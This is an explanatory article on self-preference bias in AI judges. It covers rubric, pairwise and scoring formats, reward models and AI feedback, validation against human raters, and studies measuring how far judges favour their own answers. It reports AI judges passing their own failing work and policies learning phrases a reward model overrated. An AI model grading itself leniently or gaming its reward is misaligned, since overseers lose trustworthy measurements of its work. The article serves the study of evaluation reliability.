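# Self-preference bias in AI judges and the circular validation of AI feedback

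## What is an AI judge, and why is it used in place of people?

An AI judge is a language model that grades the answers of other language models. Given a question and one or more answers, it may pick the better answer, give an answer a score, or decide whether an answer meets each of several requirements. People used to do most of this grading on open-ended tasks, such as writing a travel blog post or a legal memo, because no program can check such answers against a key. Language models now do a large share of it, both to rank finished AI systems and to train new ones. Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, call the use of AI judges the de facto approach to evaluating what language models write.

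### What the judge reads and what it returns

An AI judge is usually an ordinary chat model given a written instruction, called the prompt. A well-known template comes from *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023), which tested whether OpenAI's GPT-4 could stand in for human raters. The prompt instructs the model to act as an impartial judge, to consider helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail, and to ignore the order and length of the answers. The model must write a short explanation and then end with A or B for the better answer, or C for a tie. The user's question and the two answers follow these instructions, and a program reads the letter from the model's response.

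That format is pairwise comparison. In one example from Zheng and colleagues, the user asks what happens when the US central bank buys bonds, then asks for three ways this affects daily life. One model gave near-repetitions of "increasing the money supply", while the other explained effects on interest rates, inflation and employment. GPT-4 picked the latter. Because the order of the answers can sway a judge, the researchers ran each comparison twice, swapping the order the second time, and counted a win only when the same answer won both times.

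A judge can also score a single answer, on a scale of 1 to 10 in Zheng and colleagues' version. GPT-4 gave the small open model Vicuna-13B an average of 6.39 over 80 two-turn questions, and gave its own answers an average of 8.99. Scoring scales better than comparing pairs because it needs only one verdict per answer, whereas ten systems make 45 pairs and a hundred make 4,950. But Zheng and colleagues warned that scoring may miss fine differences between two systems, and that the scores can change if the judge model changes.

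The third format is the rubric, a list of yes-or-no criteria that the judge ticks off one by one. A criterion can be as bare as "no commas", an example from Pombal and colleagues, or as technical as whether a program has run on every dataset in a paper and recorded its results. The score is then a weighted share of the ticks,

score = Σ wⱼsⱼ / Σ wⱼ,

where sⱼ is 1 if the answer meets criterion j and 0 if it does not, and wⱼ is that criterion's importance. An answer that meets criteria of weight 5 and 3 and misses one of weight 2 gets 8/10.

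Rubrics suit long professional work, and they can contain dozens of criteria. *MKA* (Singh, Yogin and colleagues, 2026) describes a Google DeepMind benchmark of 200 tasks for architects, accountants, radiologists and others, with an average of 71 criteria per task. The judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, opens the finished spreadsheet or slide deck in a sealed container, renders the pages as images, runs code to inspect the formulas, and returns a pass or fail with a reason for every criterion. It isn't given the files that the task started from, so the rubric has to state the correct values.

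### Measuring a model and training one

Testers use an AI judge's verdicts to measure finished systems, and developers use them as rewards in training. If the judge makes a mistake during testing, the reported result is wrong but the system doesn't change. Training changes the system so that it gets more reward, so the system can learn the judge's mistakes.

Training usually runs through a reward model. People cannot sit beside a training run and grade every attempt, so developers first collect a fixed set of comparisons, typically tens of thousands, each recording which of two answers a rater preferred. They then train a model to attach a single number r to any answer, so that preferred answers tend to get higher numbers. In the common formulation, the probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is

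P(A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores mean that each answer has a 50% chance of being preferred, and a lead of 2 means that the higher-scoring answer has about an 88% chance. Training adjusts the model until these probabilities fit the recorded choices. The model can then score answers that no person has rated, so it is also a kind of AI judge, though it outputs only a number.

Reinforcement learning is the step that uses the score. The model being trained, called the policy, writes an answer to a prompt. The reward model scores the answer, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy's parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. This repeats with new prompts, usually with a penalty that keeps the policy from moving too far from its starting point. When the reward model is trained on human comparisons, the method is called reinforcement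 learning from human feedback. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022) notes that even then, the reward comes from a model and not from a person looking at the answer.

AI feedback also removes people from the start of that chain. The method began with Constitutional AI, in which Bai and colleagues at Anthropic set out to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers without using any human labels for harm. First, a model criticised and rewrote its own answers to provocative prompts according to written principles (the "constitution"), and the team trained a model on the rewrites. That model then produced two answers to each harmful prompt, and a separate feedback model compared them using one of 16 principles, drawn at random. One principle was to choose the response that "a wise, ethical, polite and friendly person would more likely say". The team recorded the probability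 that the feedback model assigned to each answer, so a pair could enter the data as a 70–30 preference instead of a win for one answer.

This gave 182,831 comparisons on harmlessness. The team mixed them with 135,296 human comparisons on helpfulness, trained one reward model on both, and ran reinforcement learning as before. People still did the final check, and crowdworkers preferred the result to assistants trained on human harm labels. However, policies trained for too long became overly harsh, or put stock comfort such as "you are valid, valued, and cared for" into most of their answers to provocative prompts. The reward model evidently scored such phrases well. Developers have since used rubrics in training too, and Pombal and colleagues cite several projects that compute reward from the criteria a response meets.

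### What a rating costs

Among the reasons Bai and colleagues gave for replacing human judges with AI were that AI systems may come to outperform the people who supervise them, and that developers would no longer have to collect new human labels each time they changed the training objective. AI judges are also cheaper than human ones.

*RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) put the price of a preference label at $0.06 from an AI and $0.67 from a person. *Verbosity Bias in Preference Labeling by Large Language Models* (2023) gave similar figures of about $0.05 for a model's evaluation and $0.75 for three minutes of a person's time. AI labeling was also much faster. For *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024), 1,200 crowd annotations cost $572 and went through about five rounds of review, while GPT-4 took about eight minutes and cost $4.50 for each wording of the prompt.

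Prices have fallen since. In *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop?* (2026), it cost $416 to have people label 5,000 TikTok comments for hate speech, or 8.3 cents a label. GPT-5.2 labelled nearly 26,000 for $28, or about a tenth of a cent each. Sorting comments is easier than comparing essays, but even on a video task in *PlaylistEval* (2026), 17 judges scored 630 pairs each for a total of $340, or about three cents a verdict.

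The gap is far wider for expert work. In *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), professionals compared pieces of work from their own occupations for OpenAI, and each comparison took over an hour on average. Mercor, a firm that supplies experts to AI developers, says it pays $111 an hour on average, according to *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* from the Swedish business site Dagens PS. Some advertised rates are much higher, and PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) found recruiters offering attorneys $400 an hour. These figures come from different companies, so combining them gives only a rough estimate, but one careful expert comparison plausibly costs more than $100. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) found that an expert can take tens of hours to grade a single attempt to replicate a machine-learning paper, while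 its AI judge graded one for about $66.

Training needs more verdicts than a panel of people could practically supply. Constitutional AI used about 1.28 million prompts for reinforcement learning. At three minutes per answer, one person would need about 64,000 hours, or roughly thirty years of full-time work, to rate a single answer to each prompt.

People still do part of the work. Mint's *Job seekers find a new source of income* reported that Mercor took on over 30,000 contractors in 2025, and Dagens PS describes experts who write cases hard enough to make a model fail and then correct its answer. In MKA, an expert spent three to eight hours on each task, much of it on the model solution and the rubric. So much of the expensive human work now happens before grading starts.

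A developer can save time and money on the grading itself. Suppose it has paid experts once and found that the judge's ratings agree with theirs about as often as the experts agree with each other. Another thousand expert ratings would be expensive and delay the work, and the evidence so far suggests they would mostly match what the judge produces the same afternoon. Every new version of the policy also has to be measured again. The developer therefore stops buying expert ratings and relies on the judge alone, which is sensible as long as the validation still holds.

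### How developers validate a judge

To validate a judge, researchers usually collect human ratings on a sample of answers, called the validation set, and run the judge on the same answers. They then compute the agreement, meaning the share of cases in which the judge and a person give the same verdict, and compare it with the same share for pairs of people. If the two figures are close, they treat the judge as another competent rater and use it on its own. *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) identifies this reasoning as convergent validity, the term in measurement theory for trusting a new measure because it correlates with one that people already trust.

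A judge's consistency with itself does not show that it agrees with people. In *When Consistency Does Not Mean Reliability*, Tiwari (2026) had two small open models each score the same 300 answers three times. The answers came from GPT-2, a very weak model by today's standards. One judge gave the same score all three times for 97% of the answers, and the other did so for 92%. Their scores correlated with the human ratings at only 0.275 and 0.340, although the nine human raters correlated with one another at 0.967.

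AI judges gained credibility from a 2023 study of GPT-4 by Zheng and colleagues. They collected answers from six models to the 80 questions of their benchmark, MT-Bench, and about 3,000 votes on those answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students. On the first turn of each conversation, GPT-4 agreed with people in 85% of cases, and people agreed with each other in 81%. Those percentages exclude ties and every case in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the order of the answers was swapped, which removes over a third of the comparisons between GPT-4 and people (859 of 1,343 remain). With everything included, the figures were 66% and 63%. Agreement rose from 70% when the two competing models were well matched to nearly 100% when one was much stronger. Some agreement is also due to chance. *Rating Roulette* (2025) re-examined the MT-Bench votes and found 83% agreement between people, but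 only 0.478 after correction for chance, on a scale where 1 is perfect.

Researchers still use the same procedure, with varying results. In GDPval, OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, while experts agreed with each other 71% of the time, and Patwardhan and colleagues continued to recommend human comparison. Singh and colleagues had three experts grade one piece of work for each of 50 tasks. Their judge agreed with the experts on 96.2% of criteria, and the experts agreed with each other on 99.8%. Agreement can be this high because the criteria mostly concern facts, such as a computed value and its tolerance. The judge still passed 7.1% of the criteria that most of the experts had failed. It then graded four models on all 200 tasks alone, producing more than 57,000 verdicts.

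One doubt about AI judges is whether they favour their own responses or those of related models. Zheng and colleagues suspected this in 2023 but had too little data to tell. The GDPval grader, built on GPT-5, agreed less well with experts when grading capable OpenAI models, and Patwardhan and colleagues connected this to evidence that models often favour their own responses. Singh and colleagues chose an OpenAI judge to avoid favouring Google's Gemini, and saw no sign that it favoured OpenAI's models, since OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra came last of the four. This is weak evidence, because the judge could have overrated Astra by a few points and still ranked it last.

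The other doubt is whether the validation still holds once developers build models to score well with the judge. A validation set can only contain answers from models that exist when the ratings are collected. *Frontier AI performance across the business disciplines* (2026) found that its grader came within ten points of a human score in 40% of cases, compared with 46.7% for two people. It nonetheless concludes that the procedure is fit for tracking progress across model generations. A later generation may have been trained on the verdicts of the same judge or a closely related model. Its answers could then differ from the validated sample in the ways the judge rewards, and a high score might reflect only that training.

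## Do AI judges favour their own answers, and by how much?

Some AI judges favour their own answers, some mark them down, and a few do either depending on the task. The size of the effect depends heavily on how researchers measure it.

### Measuring self-preference

The simplest measure of self-preference is the judge's average score for its own answers minus its average score for everyone else's. On MT-Bench, GPT-4 scored its own answers 2.6 points higher than Vicuna-13B's. But GPT-4 was a much stronger model, so a fair judge would also have reported a large gap. The measure can also miss real bias. Suppose a weak model writes answers worth 5 points, its rivals write answers worth 7, and the weak model, acting as judge, gives everyone a 7. The gap is zero, even though the judge overrated its own answers by two points.

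Self-preference here means that a judge overrates its own outputs by more than it overrates comparable outputs from others. To measure this, researchers need a reference label, which is a verdict they take as true. The label can come from people, a program or a panel of other models.

Where people have compared the same answers, researchers can compute the judge's excess preference:

excess = (share of comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer) − (share in which people pick that answer).

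If a judge picks its own answers 60% of the time and people pick those answers 50% of the time, the excess is 10 percentage points. Some of that excess may come from a preference that many AI judges share, such as one for long answers. Researchers can account for this by measuring the excess for unrelated judges on the same answers and subtracting it. If unrelated judges pick the answers 56% of the time, their excess is 6 points, which leaves 4 points of self-preference.

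For pass-or-fail criteria, Pombal and colleagues use a ratio. They take all the criteria that a model's answers really fail and count how often the judge marks them as met. This share is the judge's false-positive rate. Then

ratio = (false-positive rate on the judge's own answers) / (average false-positive rate on unrelated models' answers).

A ratio of 1 means no self-preference, and a ratio of 2 means the judge passes its own failures twice as often as other models' failures. A judge that is equally lenient with all models still gets a ratio of 1. The comparison excludes other models from the judge's own family, because the judge may favour them too.

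### Criteria that a program can check

Pombal and colleagues had twelve models from Google, Meta, Alibaba, OpenAI and Anthropic answer the same tasks, then had each model grade all twelve sets of answers. In two of the three benchmarks, a program supplied the reference labels. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions that software can check. LiveCodeBench consists of programming problems with hidden tests, and the judge had to determine whether a piece of code passed each test. The team used 177 recent problems with 5,685 tests, to reduce the chance that the problems had appeared in the models' training data.

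On code, the ratios ran from 0.83 to 20.15. Eight of the twelve judges had a ratio above 1 by more than sampling error could explain, and the other four had no clear preference either way. The ratio alone gives a poor picture of what happened, as the underlying rates for six of the judges show:

| Judge | Own failed tests accepted | Unrelated models' failed tests accepted | Difference (points) | Ratio |
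|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | +36.1 | 20.15 |
| GPT-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | +16.6 | 5.97 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 28.8% | 13.0% | +15.8 | 2.21 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | +13.0 | 1.78 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | +19.9 | 1.34 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | −1.3 | 0.83 |

GPT-5's ratio of 20 is large mainly because GPT-5 judged other models' code very accurately. It got 97% of its verdicts right overall and accepted fewer than 2% of unrelated models' failed tests, so even a moderate false-positive rate on its own code produces a large ratio. Llama 4 Maverick has a larger percentage-point difference than GPT-oss-120B but a far smaller ratio, because it accepted most failures from every model.

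The effect on GPT-5's score was also small. Its code failed 337 tests, and as a judge it wrongly accepted 128 of those failures, which would raise its own score by 2.3 percentage points. Llama 4 Scout, whose code failed about half of the tests, would gain around 19 points if a judge accepted its failures at the same rate. GPT-5's rare failures may also be subtler than other models' and harder for any judge to catch.

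On IFEval, eleven of the twelve ratios were above 1, but only two were clearly so: Gemma 3 27B at 1.08 and Qwen 3 235B at 1.30. GPT-5 had the highest ratio, 1.47, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.48 to 2.53 because its answers failed only 32 criteria. It accepted seven of those failures. If it had caught two of the seven, its ratio would have been about 1.05. Gemma 3 4B accepted 99% of its own failures and 96% of unrelated models' failures. Even if it had accepted all of its own, its ratio would have been only about 1.04. The mostly null result on IFEval is therefore weak evidence that judges are fair.

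Pombal and colleagues also compared whole answers on IFEval, measuring how often a judge ranked an answer equal to or above another that had actually met a larger share of the criteria. GPT-5's ratio on this measure was 1.66, with an interval that excludes 1. For every judge, at least 88% of these errors on its own answers were ties that should have been losses. In this format, judges therefore seldom preferred their own answer when it was worse.

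Nine of the judges repeated the IFEval task in other formats, always with the same criteria. Self-preference was considerably stronger when they picked the better of two answers than when they ticked off criteria. Giving one overall score produced about as much self-preference as ticking off criteria. Choosing between two answers may increase self-preference because a judge can recognise its own answer more easily next to someone else's. Pombal and colleagues left GPT-5 and the two Claude models out of this comparison to save money, so it doesn't cover some of the strongest judges.

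### Medical advice without an answer key

The third benchmark, HealthBench, has 5,000 medical conversations and 48,562 criteria written by people. Many of the criteria require judgement on matters such as tone. No program can check these, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five AI judges, one from each developer, as the reference label.

Six of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1, with GPT-5 highest at 1.54. Four had ratios clearly below 1, meaning that they accepted their own failures less often than those of unrelated models. Llama 4 Maverick had the lowest, at 0.71. The other two judges' ratios were indistinguishable from 1.

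These figures depend partly on which models are on the panel. If the panel includes the judge or a close relative, the reference labels share some of the judge's bias, so less of it is measured. When Pombal and colleagues removed the OpenAI model from the panel, GPT-5's ratio rose from 1.54 to 1.67 and GPT-oss-120B's rose from 1.00 to 1.26. The ratios of other developers' judges hardly changed when their own developer's model was removed.

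The team measured the effect on benchmark scores by subtracting the panel's score for each model from the judge's score, then subtracting the judge's average difference from the panel across all twelve models. On this measure, Gemma 3 4B gave itself 10.9 extra points on a 100-point scale, and GPT-5 gave itself 4.6. The other ten judges gave themselves between −2.1 and +2.6 points.

A shift of 11 points can change a ranking substantially. The panel ranked Gemma 3 4B tenth of the twelve models, more than 23 points behind GPT-5. With Gemma 3 4B as the only judge, the two would be practically level in fourth place, because Gemma also marked GPT-5 down by 12.5 points. With GPT-5 as the only judge, GPT-5 would still come first, as it did with the panel, but its lead over GPT-oss-120B would grow from 8 points to 14.

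Some of Gemma 3 4B's shift probably comes from leniency rather than self-preference. A lenient judge helps weak models most, because they have more failures to overlook. Gemma 3 12B, for example, overrated the two Llama models, the weakest of the twelve, by more than 5 points each and underrated GPT-5 by 8. Leniency doesn't explain why GPT-5 favoured itself, because GPT-5 was the strongest model in the study and nine of the eleven other judges marked it down relative to the rest.

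The ratio and the score shift can even indicate opposite biases. Llama 4 Scout had a ratio of 0.80 but raised its own score by 2.6 points, while Gemma 3 27B had a ratio of 1.10 but lowered its own score by 1.1 points. The ratio counts only failures that the judge wrongly passed. The score also depends on how often the judge rejects good work, the weight of each criterion, and how many failures there were to overlook.

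Pombal and colleagues then fitted a statistical model to about 212,000 verdicts on failed criteria to find which kinds of criteria judges favour themselves on most. Pooled together, the twelve judges showed no overall tendency to overrate their own answers, mainly because some favoured themselves and others marked themselves down. The effect did vary with the topic of the conversation. In conversations that tested how well the model communicates, the odds of a judge overrating an answer rose by a further factor of 6.5 when the answer was its own, although the interval runs from about 1.1 to 38. The factor was about 2 for emergency referrals and for global health. Criteria that graded the quality of communication showed no more self-preference than criteria about accuracy, so these results don't show that vague criteria invite it.

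### Comparing judges with people

A panel of AI judges is a questionable standard for testing whether AI judges are biased. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) uses human labels instead. Fifteen annotators compared pairs of model answers in seven languages, from English to Yoruba, and spent about 12 minutes on each pair. For 2,205 pairs, they recorded which answer was more relevant, more natural, more truthful, safer and better overall, or called a tie. Only one annotator labelled each pair, and a reviewer then checked it, so we don't know how often two annotators would have agreed.

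Twelve AI judges then compared the same answers in both orders. For each of twelve pairings of a judge with a writer, Mikhailov and colleagues measured how much more the judge favoured the writer's answers than the human labellers did, then subtracted the average excess of six unrelated control judges. Nine of the twelve results were positive, ranging from +5.2 to +11.0 points.

Only two of the twelve pairings tested a model on its own answers, though, and their results went in opposite directions. GPT-4o-mini favoured its own answers by 10.0 points (interval 8.4 to 11.5), while Meta's Llama 3.3 70B disfavoured its own by 3.2 points (interval 1.1 to 5.6). The other ten pairings tested a judge on a related model's answers.

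The human labels also largely cancel out of these figures. In the worked example above, the judge's excess was 60 − 50 and the control judges' excess was 56 − 50, so subtracting one from the other removes the human figure of 50 and leaves 60 − 56. The cancellation is only approximate in practice because some judges failed to return usable verdicts on some pairs. GPT-4o-mini's +10.0 therefore mostly means that it favoured its own answers more than the control judges did, and the measure would miss any overrating that all the judges shared. Shared overrating is a real possibility, since the five best judges in the study agreed with one another more than they agreed with people, at 0.46 against 0.28 on a scale corrected for chance.

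Length could explain both of the results on a model's own answers. GPT-4o-mini wrote the longest answers on average in all six languages in which it supplied any. In Norwegian, its answers averaged 395 words, against 137 to 270 for the other models. It also had the strongest preference for length of the twelve judges, favouring the longer answer 11.3 points more than people did. Llama 3.3 70B had nearly as strong a preference, at 9.9 points, but wrote much shorter answers than GPT-4o-mini. If each judge had simply been rewarding long answers, GPT-4o-mini would have appeared to favour itself and Llama 3.3 70B would not, which is what happened.

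Length doesn't explain all of the favouritism in the study. Claude Sonnet 4 generally leaned towards long answers, but it favoured those of Claude 3.7 Sonnet by 7.6 points even though they were among the shortest. However, that is a preference for a related model's answers. The evidence here that a judge favours its own answers, as distinct from answers with features it prefers, comes from one model.

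### Does a more capable judge show less bias?

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, tested whether better models are also fairer judges. They used 20 models and 100 everyday requests, such as how to clean a showerhead. Each judge had to choose between its own answer and another of equal quality, so that quality could not explain the choice.

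First, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro scored every answer from 0 to 10, and the team treated two answers as equal if their average scores differed by no more than 0.25. Each of the 20 models then compared its own answers with their equals, seeing every pair in both orders. A choice counted only if the model picked its own answer both times. For a baseline, the same model compared equal answers that other models had written, with one of the two marked in advance as the target. Then

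self-preference = (share of pairs in which it picks its own answer both times) − (share in which it picks the target both times).

The baseline accounts for how often the order of the answers sways the judge. A judge that mostly picks the first answer will rarely choose the same one again when the order is swapped, whether or not it wrote either of them.

Meituan's LongCat-Flash-Chat favoured itself most. It picked its own answer in 74.1% of pairs against a baseline of 43.4%, a difference of 30.7 percentage points. Claude Sonnet 4.5 favoured itself least, picking its own answer in 19.3% of pairs against a baseline of 42.2%, a difference of −22.9 points. Eight models picked their own answers more often than the baseline, nine picked them less often, and three were close to it. The average difference across all 20 models was under 2 points. Individual judges differ widely, but there is little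 sign of a general tendency towards self-preference.

The reliability of these figures depends on whether the "equal" answers really were equal. The two scoring models disagreed by 0.54 points on average, more than twice the difference the team was willing to ignore. Three experts sorted 1,000 answers into groups of equal quality, and their grouping matched the automatic one for 79.8% of pairs. The team picked difficult cases for this check, so the match may be better on easier ones. Still, if LongCat's answers were slightly better than the scores from GPT-5 and Gemini indicated, some of its apparent self-preference would be accurate judgement.

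Yang and colleagues found no significant correlation between the quality of a model's answers and its self-preference, so a developer can't assume that the most capable judge will be impartial. They also tested whether each judge could identify the better answer when the two differed by at least 2.5 points. Thirteen models did so at least 80% of the time. Of those, six favoured themselves by more than 8 points, four marked themselves down by more than 8, and three were roughly neutral. LongCat had the best score on this test, at 87%, and the strongest self-preference. Grok-4-Fast scored 85% and had a self-preference of only 3.5 points.

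Letting a judge reason for longer doesn't seem to make it fairer. In the study by Pombal and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was the only judge with an IFEval ratio below 1, at 0.98. When the team set its reasoning effort explicitly, even to low, its accuracy rose from 84% to 92% and its ratio rose to about 1.6. Some of that increase may be arithmetic, because a more accurate judge makes fewer errors on other models' answers, which shrinks the ratio's denominator. GPT-5's ratio stayed between about 1.5 and 1.7 at every level of effort.

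The same model can also show different biases in different studies. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the strongest bias against itself in Yang and colleagues' test, but in another study it accepted its own failing code 1.8 times as often as unrelated models' failing code. Llama 3.3 70B was more consistent, marking its own answers down in both Yang and colleagues' test and PRIMEAPE. Developers who want to know whether a judge favours itself probably have to test it on their own task.

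### When the rival is a person

All of these comparisons were between models, and a judge may behave differently when the alternative is human-written. *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring* (2025) found that models choosing between résumé summaries preferred their own to human-written ones, while comparisons between models gave mixed results. That pattern would make sense if the judges favoured machine-written text in general and it mattered less which model had written it.

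### Effect sizes compared

The studies that compared models with one another report their results in different units, so a larger number in one row doesn't mean a stronger bias.

| Study and task | Reference label | Self-preference |
|---|---|---|
| Pombal and colleagues, code | Program | Ratios 0.83 to 20.15; 8 of 12 judges clearly above 1, none clearly below |
| Pombal and colleagues, IFEval | Program | Ratios 0.98 to 1.47; 2 of 12 clearly above 1, none clearly below |
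| Pombal and colleagues, HealthBench | Panel of five AI judges | Ratios 0.71 to 1.54; 6 of 12 clearly above 1, 4 clearly below; score shifts of −2.1 to +10.9 points |
| Mikhailov and colleagues, answers in seven languages | People, with six control judges | GPT-4o-mini +10.0 points; Llama 3.3 70B −3.2 points |
| Yang and colleagues, everyday requests | Two AI judges | −22.9 to +30.7 points; 8 of 20 models favour themselves, 9 mark themselves down, 3 near zero |

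## How much of that favour is bias and how much is poor judging?

A judge can pick its own answer without being biased. The answer may be better, or the judge may have got the question wrong and be unable to tell that the other answer is right. In the second case, it might have accepted the same mistake from any model. Researchers addressed the first explanation before the second, and much of the self-preference they had measured disappears when they control for both.

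### When the judge's own answer is better

*Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2025) examines when judges are right to prefer their own answers. The study used tasks with checkable answers: mathematics problems (MATH500), multiple-choice questions on factual subjects (MMLU) and short Python programs (MBPP+). Eleven open models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families compared their own answers with those of seven other models, ranging from a very small Llama model to GPT-4o. To separate deserved from undeserved wins, the team used the questions that only one of the two models had answered correctly.

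Most of the self-preference was justified. Models that solved more problems picked their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82 on the three tasks. They were also better at identifying the correct answer. When Qwen2.5-72B picked its own answer on MATH500, that answer was the correct one 96.6% of the time. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still picked its own 86% of the time.

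Both figures can be true because a strong model is rarely wrong. Suppose a model is right on 95 of these questions and wrong on 5, and picks its own answer on 90 of the 95 and 4 of the 5. When it picks its own answer, that answer is correct 96% of the time (90 of 94), yet it also picks its own answer in 80% of the cases where it was wrong.

For open-ended tasks, *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the combined verdict of three models, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3, as its "gold judgment". It measured a judge's excess preference for its own answers by comparing the judge's choices with the panel's instead of with people's.

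In one comparison between answers from Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B, the panel picked Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time. Qwen picked its own answers 52.3% of the time, so it underrated them by 2.2 points. Comparing Qwen's judgments only with Llama's would make Qwen look slightly biased towards itself, because Llama picked Qwen's answers just 50.0% of the time.

The reasoning behind the measure uses the same S-shaped formula as reward models. If δ is the true difference in quality and b is the judge's bias towards its own answer, then

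P(judge picks its own answer) = 1 / (1 + e^−(δ + b)).

A fair judge has b = 0, so subtracting its probability from the actual judge's leaves the effect of b. That effect depends on how close the two answers are in quality. A bias of 0.5 adds about 12 percentage points when the answers are equally good, but only about 2 points when the judge's own answer leads by 3. The same judge can therefore seem more or less biased depending on its opponent.

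The method also depends on the panel being right. Chen, Wang and colleagues had people compare 100 pairs of answers from two Llama models. The people preferred the larger model's answer 63% of the time and the panel 66%, but they agreed on only 74 of the 100 pairs. At those rates they would have agreed on about 54 pairs by chance, so the chance-corrected agreement is roughly 0.43. A panel like this can estimate an overall win rate fairly well and still mislabel many individual answers.

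When judges give scores instead of picking winners, researchers also have to account for how strict each judge is, since a harsh judge may give its own answer a low score and still rank it first. *Play Favorites* (Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues, 2025) used a regression to compare a judge's scores with an independent judge's, adjusting for systematic differences between the two, and still found that models favoured their own answers.

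### Splitting the bias into two kinds of error

An overall bias figure combines two mistakes. A judge can pick its own answer when that answer is worse, or reject its own answer when it is better. The share of its worse answers that it picks anyway is its unearned credit. The share of its better answers that it correctly picks is its recognised merit. If accuracy is the share of comparisons in which the judge's own answer really is better, then

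bias = (1 − accuracy) × unearned credit − accuracy × (1 − recognised merit).

*Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula. For a judge with an accuracy of 0.6, unearned credit of 0.45 and recognised merit of 0.9, the first term is 0.4 × 0.45 = 0.18 and the second is 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06. The bias is the difference, 0.12, which is also the gap between the 72% of comparisons in which the judge picks its own answer and the 60% it deserves to win.

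The two mistakes can cancel out. If recognised merit fell to 0.7, both terms would be 0.18 and the bias would be zero, even though the judge would still pick 45% of its own worse answers.

A judge that picks at random can also look heavily biased. It chooses its own answer half the time, so if its answers deserve to win only 10% of the time, it will show a bias of 40 points without favouring either side. Chen, Wang and colleagues found a bias of 41.7 points for the very small Qwen2.5-0.5B when it compared its answers with Llama-3.1-70B's, and only 2.1 points for Qwen2.5-14B. They concluded that larger models make fairer judges, but the small model might have been guessing.

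### When the judge can't tell

Roytburg and colleagues tested this by replacing the judge's answer with another model's equally unsuccessful one. Suppose the question is the capital of Australia. The judge's own answer was Sydney, and its opponent's answer was Canberra. The test then runs as follows:

1. Show the judge both answers, in both orders, and record the average probability that it picks Sydney. Say this is 60%.
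2. Find another model whose answer also lost to Canberra, perhaps because it was also Sydney.
3. Show the same judge that model's answer against the same Canberra answer. Say it picks the wrong answer 55% of the time.
4. Subtract. The excess is 5 points.

If several models gave losing answers, the researchers averaged over them. A judge that guesses, or that mistakes Sydney for the capital, should make the same mistake in steps 1 and 3, so its excess should be zero. Only the excess counts as self-preference. The comparison resembles the ratio that Pombal and colleagues used for rubrics, but it matches the answers question by question.

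The team reran four earlier studies this way, including both by Chen and colleagues, with 16 judges on nine datasets. Across 37,448 pairs, only about 10.4% of the measured self-preference exceeded the control. The results remained statistically significant for 28 of the 54 listed combinations of judge and dataset.

The 10.4% matches a simple average, over 50 of those combinations, of the excess as a share of unearned credit. Judges that marked themselves down offset others that favoured themselves, so a small average is compatible with a large bias in particular judges. The average leaves out four results on news summaries, all negative, which would lower it to about 6.5%. The percentage is also a share of all unearned credit, and even an impartial judge has some if it makes mistakes.

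On MMLU, for example, Llama-3.1-8B picked its own wrong answers with an average probability of 35.5%, only 0.3 points higher than for other models' wrong answers. For Gemma-2-27B, the probability was 43.2% and the excess was 0.9 points. The excess was much larger for Llama-3.3-70B, at 23.3 points on a probability of 65.4%, and for Qwen2.5-72B, at 19.3 points on 62.0%. Both picked other models' wrong answers a little over 42% of the time, so they were about one and a half times as likely to pick a wrong answer when it was their own. These two results rest on only 58 and 50 wrong answers, but both are statistically significant.

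The Qwen models on AlpacaEval, a set of everyday requests, show how much the control can change the picture. All of them compared their answers with Llama-3.1-70B's, and the middle column follows from the other two by subtraction:

| Judge | Picks its own worse answer | Picks another model's worse answer | Excess (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | 50.0% | −0.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 48.7% | 49.1% | −0.4 |
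| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | 43.7% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.8% | 32.5% | +3.3 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 15.7% | +9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 10.4% | +11.9 |

The smallest model's judgments were close to random. The larger models made fewer mistakes of both kinds, but they improved more at rejecting other models' bad answers than at rejecting their own. The same data therefore support the opposite of Chen, Wang and colleagues' conclusion that larger models are fairer.

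### How good is the control?

The comparison is fair only if the substitute answer is as bad as the judge's own, but the test guarantees only that both lost to the same opponent, possibly by different margins. A strong judge's substitutes will tend to come from weaker models, so they may be easier to reject, which would inflate the excess. For a weak judge, the substitutes may be harder to reject, which would shrink it. This could produce some of the pattern in the Qwen table.

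Roytburg and colleagues found a correlation of 0.85 between the judges' win rates and those of their substitutes, which is reassuring but leaves room for mismatches. They also repeated the test on the three checkable tasks using only the two models closest to the judge in accuracy. On average across those tasks, Qwen2.5-32B's excess fell from 11.6 points to 3.9, which is about the size of its standard error, and Qwen2.5-72B's fell from 12.8 to 7.9. They describe the findings as consistent across methods, and most judges did stay close to zero, but the size of the remaining bias clearly depends on the choice of substitutes.

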